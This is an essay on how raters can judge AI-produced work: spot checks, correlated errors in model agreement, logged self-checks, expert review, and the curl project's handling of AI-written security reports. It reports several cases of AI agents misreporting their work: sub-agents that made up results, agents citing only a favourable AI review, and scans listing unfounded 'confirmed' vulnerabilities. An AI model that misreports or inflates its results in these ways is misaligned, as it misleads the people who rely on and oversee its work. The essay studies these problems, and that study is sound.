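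### Random spot checks

Most reports don't come with tests, but a rater can still check some of their claims. Suppose the supplier report contains 40 factual claims, 4 of them false, and the rater picks 8 at random and traces each to its source. The chance that the first claim is true is 36/40. If it is, the chance that the second is true is 35/39, and so on. Multiplying the eight fractions gives a 39% chance of finding no error. If 10 of the 40 claims are false, the chance is 8%.

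A spot check is therefore better for catching very careless work than for confirming that work is good. Suppose half of all reports contain no false claims and the other half contain 4 each. If a rater checks 8 claims in a report and finds none false, the probability that the report has no false claims rises from 50% to 72%. If the bad reports contain 10 false claims each, it rises to 93%.

Unlike a show of effort, a spot check still works when everyone knows about it. A producer who can't tell which 8 of 40 claims the rater will check has to get all 40 right to be sure of passing. This works only if the rater chooses the claims at random after receiving the report. If the rater always checks the first page, producers will soon learn to concentrate on that page.

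Longer reports don't need many more checks. If 40 of a report's 400 claims are false, checking 8 claims has a 43% chance of missing every error, close to the 39% for the shorter report with the same share of errors. This is useful when producers can write ten times as much with almost no extra effort.

A producer can still make errors harder to find by adding trivial but true claims. Adding 40 of these to the report with 4 false claims raises the chance that a check finds no error from 39% to 65%. The rater's best response is to sample only the claims that the verdict depends on. If there are 15 such claims, including all 4 false ones, a check of 8 has only a 3% chance of finding no error.

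The more certain the rater wants to be, the more claims they have to check. If 4 of 40 claims are false, the rater needs about 20 random checks to reduce the chance of missing them all to 5%. If only one is false, the rater will still miss it half the time with 20 checks. When one claim could decide the matter, such as whether the supplier has defaulted on a loan, the rater should check that claim directly.

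Checking what a report contains doesn't reveal what it leaves out. A report could describe 40 facts accurately and omit the loan that is about to bankrupt the supplier. To catch omissions, auditors also choose source documents and look for them in the accounts. The rater could similarly pick a few filings at random and see whether the report takes account of them. Someone without accounting training can do much of this, since comparing two figures is easier than judging what they mean.

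### Agreement between independent attempts

A rater who can't check an answer may ask for a second one and see whether they match. Suppose each attempt is right 40% of the time and errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers. Both attempts are right 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. They give the same wrong answer 0.6 × 0.6 × 1/6 = 6% of the time. So when they agree, they are right 16/22, or 73%, of the time.

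Now suppose that every error leads to the same wrong answer. Both attempts give that answer 36% of the time and the right one 16% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 16/52, or 31%, of the time. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, so agreement is now a reason to doubt the answer, even though the attempts agree more than twice as often as before.

The table extends the example. It assumes that one attempt's being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong.

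| When both attempts are wrong, how often they match | Chance that a matching answer is right, if each attempt is right 40% of the time | The same, if each is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (six equally likely errors) | 73% | 99% |
| 33% (three equally likely errors) | 57% | 98% |
| 60% | 43% | 96% |
| 87% | 34% | 95% |
| 100% | 31% | 94% |

Measurements place real models far down this table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option about 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

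*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one to trust.

Models also tend to be wrong on the same questions, which the table leaves out. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. By a rough calculation from these averages, when two of them agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with more than 99% if their errors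 were independent.

A common way to express this loss is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the answer is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges built from five smaller open models. The panel therefore reduces random variation about as much as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5, independent judges would, though 3.5 judges wouldn't necessarily be as accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones on three sets of language questions, and that the best single judge did at least as well as the panel every time. With the correlation of 0.391 in its main data, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

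Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller open models. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges. On one of the two datasets, though, the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the open models made many more mistakes.

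In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on 17 problems, but no vote among these models could have produced the right answer to any of them. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models failed on the same 12.7%.

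Agreement is even weaker evidence of correctness when all the attempts come from one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. On about three-quarters of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority was wrong on 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, so newer models may do better. Agreement was still useful for deciding when to stop generating answers. Stopping once the answers had settled took 60% fewer attempts and led to no more errors than taking all 50.

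*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Agreement across independently trained models could outperform process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The paper identifies independence of errors as the decisive condition, so its result doesn't conflict with the other findings.

If a producer knows that the rater will check whether two attempts agree, agreement is reliable evidence only if the rater arranges the second attempt. A producer who supplies both can run one model twice, or keep generating until two answers match. Even the rater's own attempts can share a source. If the supplier's published accounts leave out a loan, two excellent agents reading those accounts will agree that the loan doesn't exist. A second attempt takes little effort, but it is much more useful if it uses different documents as well as a different model.

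### Records of checks in the trajectory

An agent's trajectory often includes records of checks on its own work. These records are useful only if the rater can confirm that each check ran and could have failed.

The agent's statement that it checked isn't enough, because "all figures verified" takes the same few tokens to write whether or not it is true. A tool call and its response are better evidence, provided software outside the agent's control recorded them. Rerunning the check is better still, and the rater can do it in a minute if the agent has left a script that recalculates every ratio in the supplier report.

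It is harder to establish whether the check could have failed. The tests for SWE-bench bugs are a good model because they have to fail on the original code before anyone uses them to judge a fix. An agent's own tests may not fail when the code is wrong. On the bugs that none of the 19 coding agents solved, the best agents' wrong fixes passed the tests those agents had run themselves. A rater can test a check by putting a known mistake into the work, such as moving a decimal point in the supplier's debts, and running the check again. If the work still passes, the earlier pass was not evidence that it was correct.

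A log of checks is more reassuring if it includes some failures than if every check passed, because the failures suggest that the checks can catch errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instructed a main agent to give parts of a research project to other agents and double-check their results. They found five cases in which the other agents had made up or misreported results, all of which the main agent caught before the final draft. However, a producer who knew that such failures reassure readers could plant a few errors to catch.

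A check that always fails is no more informative. Another agent in the same study reviewed drafts of the research papers and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Human experts later rejected the papers too, but without a good paper for comparison, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewer recognized quality or would have rejected anything. The agents also consulted a more lenient outside AI reviewing tool. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. A rater who saw only that favorable review would have been misled, so it helps to know which checks a producer ran but didn't report.

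### Research that ran correctly and still failed

Some work passes every check of its parts but still has little value. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research questions without a known answer to match, so they took questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models take on. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data.

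An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' engineering was good. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the research itself. They wrote a single script that reproduced all the results. Apart from the five misreported results that the main agent caught, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything to make their conclusions more appealing.

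The research was poor because the agents chose weak experiments and concluded too much from them. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then dropped them when the results were disappointing. In the second project, the agent tried several ways of detecting the change in data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

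Easier checks would have missed most of this. The code ran, and a spot check would probably have confirmed the reported numbers. Checking for agreement might even have made things worse, because a different agent running GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative finding on the second question, again from experiments that were too small. The flaw was in the step from the evidence to the conclusion, and finding it took someone who knew what better evidence would look like.

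The AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as the human experts, but they listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The experts helped in large part by recognizing which objection was fatal.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders weren't neutral. They knew AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and have released the reviews and one project's full materials so that other experts can disagree.

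Expert judgment is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A single expert's verdict on a borderline report therefore deserves caution. Experts may also be prone to the effort heuristic, since the self-described art experts in the painting experiment relied on the reported hours about as much as novices did. It would be sensible to show an expert the report and its evidence, but not the number of tool calls.

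For work with no definite right answer, such as a forecast of how the supplier will do next year, expert judgment is the only one of these methods that can assess all of it. Hidden tests and agreement need answers that a rater can mark as right or wrong or match against other answers, so they can establish how much the supplier owes now but not whether its strategy is wise. Spot checks and records of validation can show that the facts and calculations behind the forecast are sound, though not that the forecast follows from them.

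Expert judgment is also the most expensive method. Each review in the study took days of work by someone who had already spent months on the question. Most raters can't pay for that on every report, but they can run the cheaper checks first and pay an expert to review only the reports that pass. They can also ask the expert a narrower question than whether the report is good. For the supplier, the best question might be what evidence would change the verdict, and whether the agent looked for it.

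## Judging who stands behind the work: track record, human time and money at stake

A rater who can't pay an expert to read every report can still ask who would suffer if a report were wrong. AI has made writing easy, but losing money or a good name still hurts, and answering questions still takes a person's time. These burdens might separate good producers from bad ones because a person or firm bears them, as education does in Spence's model.

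### Security reports to the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, built into phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure* (2026), puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. From April 2019 the project paid a bounty to people who reported genuine security flaws through a website called HackerOne. Stenberg has published counts of the reports for years, so it's possible to follow what happened to one effort cue, the carefully detailed report.

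Detail used to be a reasonable sign of care. Stenberg wrote in 2022 that reporters had often spent significant time finding, researching and reproducing a problem. Worthless reports arrived too, but they were usually easy to spot. Most reports were still wrong. Of the 415 that the project had received by January 2024, the team confirmed 64 (about 15%) as security flaws, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs.

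A report that arrived on December 28, 2023 was harder to dismiss. It described a memory error in proper English, with details and a proposed fix, and Stenberg thought it looked better than the average first report. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, he had read the relevant code three times without finding the error. He asked the reporter where it was, got several made-up answers, and closed the case that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but couldn't be sure. He concluded that worthless reports waste more time when they look better.

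By July 2025, about 20% of the security reports submitted to curl that year were AI "slop" and only about 5% identified genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. Each report took three or four members of the security team perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. At a 5% valid rate, the team reads twenty reports for every real vulnerability, which takes 30 to 40 hours in total even at half an hour per person per report. At the earlier valid rate of 15%, it takes 10 to 13 hours. Some team members have only about three hours a week for curl.

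In January 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop at the end of the month. The program had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

### Why the reports improved

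Submissions fell in the first two weeks without payments, although some slop still arrived, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for February 12, 2026. In March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

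Stenberg doesn't credit the end of the payments. When someone asked on social media what the project had changed, he answered, under his username bagder, that the tooling had changed and the project had changed nothing. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Money also can't fully explain the earlier flood, because HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties. Still, ending the payments may have driven away people hoping for quick money. The payments ended so close to the change in tooling that nobody can say how much each contributed.

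The team now has too many good reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg describes receiving hundreds of them within a few months, all made with some help from AI. By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year from all sources, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover.

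Detail no longer helps maintainers sort the reports. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are excessively long no matter how simple the issue is. A maintainer who opens a long, careful report in 2026 should expect it to describe a real vulnerability about as often as any other report.

### What a deposit would do

People often suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report and refund it if the report was good. Stenberg called this a rather hostile step for a project that wants to be open to everyone.

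A simple model shows why the idea is attractive. Say that reviewers accept 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones, that acceptance pays 100, and that a rejected reporter forfeits a deposit D. On average, a valid report earns

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × D = 90 − 0.1D,

and an invalid one earns

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × D = 10 − 0.9D.

Invalid reports stop paying once D is above 10/0.9, or about 11. Valid reports keep paying until D reaches 900.

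| Deposit | Average gain from a valid report | Average gain from an invalid report | Chance of being valid above which a report is worth submitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | any |
| 12 | 88.8 | −0.8 | 0.9% |
| 30 | 87 | −17 | 16% |
| 100 | 80 | −80 | 50% |

Before AI, the labor of writing a convincing report deterred bad reports, as a deposit does. A deposit burdens honest reporters less, because they get it back nine times out of ten.

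The last column of the table shows that a deposit of 12 deters only people who are almost certain their report is wrong, and Stenberg thinks many of the people who sent slop believed they were helping. Someone who submits whatever a model finds, and is right 5% of the time, still gains about 3.7 per report at that deposit and would be deterred only by one above 16. None of the deposits in the table would deter someone who is confidently mistaken, at least until they have lost a few deposits.

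Larger deposits are harder on people with little money. curl paid an average of roughly $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so a 12% deposit would be about $140 and a 30% deposit about $345. A student with a real finding might not have that to spare. Stenberg also expected that charging people in many countries would create work, through disputes and returned payments, and would keep some people with legitimate findings away. Now that curl pays nothing for reports, a deposit would cost even good reporters money on average, and they would gain only credit for the finding.

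The deposit can be much smaller if reviewers are accurate. If they accepted only 1% of invalid reports, a deposit just over 1 would be enough, or about $12 at curl's old rates. If they accepted 30%, it would have to be above 43. If they accepted half of the valid reports and half of the invalid ones, no deposit would deter invalid reports without also deterring valid ones. So a deposit can reduce the number of reports reviewers have to judge, but it can't replace their judgment.

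Reviewers also have to distinguish vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, decided that 3 weren't bugs, and found 1 completely wrong. If deposits were refunded only for confirmed vulnerabilities, Anthropic would have forfeited 40, although 41 of the findings pointed to real problems. curl had also recently raised its standard for the lowest severity level, so whether some of those deposits were refunded would have depended on when the report arrived.

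A fair scheme would refund the deposit for a useful report that used the wrong label. It should also send forfeited money outside the project, since a project that keeps it has a reason to reject borderline cases. Making decisions in public would help too. curl now assesses most claims in the open, and in *Scrutinize our assessments* Stenberg invites anyone with a convincing argument to object.

### Track records

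HackerOne already had a milder penalty, which lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes their report as not applicable. Stenberg found that this barely threatened new users, who could open another account the next week. The score also didn't help with the misleading report of December 2023, which came from an account with a decent reputation.

A bad track record hurts only someone who can't easily abandon it. In 2025, while strangers were sending them slop, curl's maintainers also worked through 809 potential issues found by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 17, 2025 reports that about 15% were real problems, which the team fixed. Although most of the list was of no use, the maintainers kept working with the two people who had brought it to them, and it presumably helped that they knew whom to go back to.

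Even an honest record takes a long time to become informative. Suppose a rater thinks an agent is equally likely to be good, judging 90% of suppliers correctly, or mediocre, judging 70% correctly. If nine of its first ten reports are correct, the chance that it's good is only 76%. If 18 of its first 20 are correct, the chance is 91%. If it takes a year to find out whether a supplier was sound, the developer may have replaced the model before the rater has 20 results.

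A model update can make the old record misleading. A curl maintainer who had learned in 2025 to ignore anything that sounded like AI would have dismissed real vulnerabilities by April 2026. A model could also get worse at a particular task, and the user might not know that it had changed. In September, Anthropic's scanner found one of the worst curl flaws in a long time, and Stenberg recommended the report as an example to follow. The batch of 45 came two months later, and the team rated nothing in it above low severity. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic doesn't disclose which model the scanner uses, so he can't tell whether the same system produced both.

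After an update, a rater can partly rebuild an agent's track record by running the new model on old cases with known outcomes, provided the model didn't learn those outcomes in training.

Relying on records also shuts out newcomers. Employers on Freelancer.com gave reputation more weight once they trusted proposals less, which disadvantages workers who have no reputation yet. The curl project would lose even more by relying on records, because most of its reports come from first-time reporters, often under pseudonyms.

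### What poor AI work reveals about its sender

People who receive a hollow AI-written memo tend to conclude that the sender couldn't be bothered. De Fine Licht (2026) argues in *AI Workslop* that this inference is unreliable. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Shirking means holding back effort, but work counts as workslop because of the output and the tool used, regardless of what the sender did or intended.

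The same memo could therefore come from a free rider who pasted in the first answer, someone who worked hard without enough time or resources, or someone outside their field who couldn't see what was wrong. A colleague who isn't an accountant might read the supplier report three times and still pass it on without noticing that the unpaid loan is missing. De Fine Licht accepts that recipients can sometimes reasonably suspect laziness, because it is a common source of such work, but he objects to treating the output as proof of it.

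A single bad memo is weak evidence about the person who sent it, because many people sometimes send bad work. De Fine Licht cites a 2026 survey by Liebscher and colleagues in which 52.5% of American desk workers admitted to having sent AI-generated work that they considered low-effort, low-quality or unhelpful. The question didn't separate effort from quality, so the result doesn't show how many of them had held back effort. Recipients said such work came from about one in five of their close colleagues. Repeated bad work from the same person is better evidence, although it may mean that a manager has given them too much to do.

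*A Costly Co-Pilot?* describes four studies in which 1,219 participants in three countries judged people who completed a task with AI to be less moral, less attractive as partners and less deserving of the result than people who did it alone. Lower perceived effort accounted for these effects. If senders expect this reaction, they have a reason to hide their use of AI, which would leave the rater knowing even less about how they worked.

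### Proof of human time

A producer could instead show that a person spent time on the work, with a video of the process, a document's revision history or a live explanation.

Students in the small "Struggle Premium" survey by Sultana and colleagues valued proof of the time spent on a work, especially process videos. But nobody checked whether the works with more visible effort were better, so the survey is only evidence of what people like to see. Someone buying a handmade gift may care that its maker spent hours on it, and for that buyer proof of time is useful even if it predicts nothing else.

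For most other work, proof that a person spent time on it is weak evidence of quality and is becoming easier to fake. An agent can save fifty successive versions of a document in an afternoon, and a person can sit in front of a camera while a model produces the work.

A live explanation is better because it tests understanding. Stenberg's follow-up questions exposed the false report in 2023, but only because the answers were bad. A reporter who passed the same questions to a current model might get good answers, so the conversation would have to happen in person or by voice. Interviews also take up the rater's time, and curl's maintainers, who get more than one report a day, couldn't interview everyone.

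Stenberg's smaller request is that a person write the first paragraph of each report, briefly explaining the problem. He says that anyone who can't write it doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. A model could write that paragraph too, so the rule mainly helps honest reporters discover that they aren't ready.

### Human time when the machine does the work well

In early 2026 the share of curl reports that proved valid was about the same as before AI, although the reports probably took much less human time. Writing a program that reproduces a flaw used to be hard for reporters. Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two" and the results are often good. The time spent on a report doesn't matter if the program triggers the flaw, and Stenberg says the security team rarely cares how someone found a problem.

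Human time still helps where the model is weak. In May 2026 curl received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent several hours checking them and found that only one was a vulnerability. Three described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. A knowledgeable person could have removed those four before sending the list. But Stenberg notes that human reporters also misjudge what counts as a vulnerability, so not just any reviewer would have been enough.

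When a model usually does well, more human time can be a bad sign, because people tend to spend it on the drafts that went wrong. Suppose a model drafts 100 supplier reports and 80 are good. An accountant skims them all, notices 15 of the 20 bad ones, spends an hour on each of those and repairs 9. This work raises the number of good reports from 80 to 89, but only 60% of the reports that took an hour are good, compared with 94% of those the accountant only skimmed.

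Freelancer.com workers who spent longer editing the tool's drafts did receive more job offers, but the tool had only a job post and a profile to work from, so a worker often had something to add. An accountant may have nothing to add to a report that is already right. Asking what the person checked is therefore more useful than asking how long they spent. Three hours of rewording could not settle whether there is an unpaid loan, but a four-minute call to the supplier's bank could.
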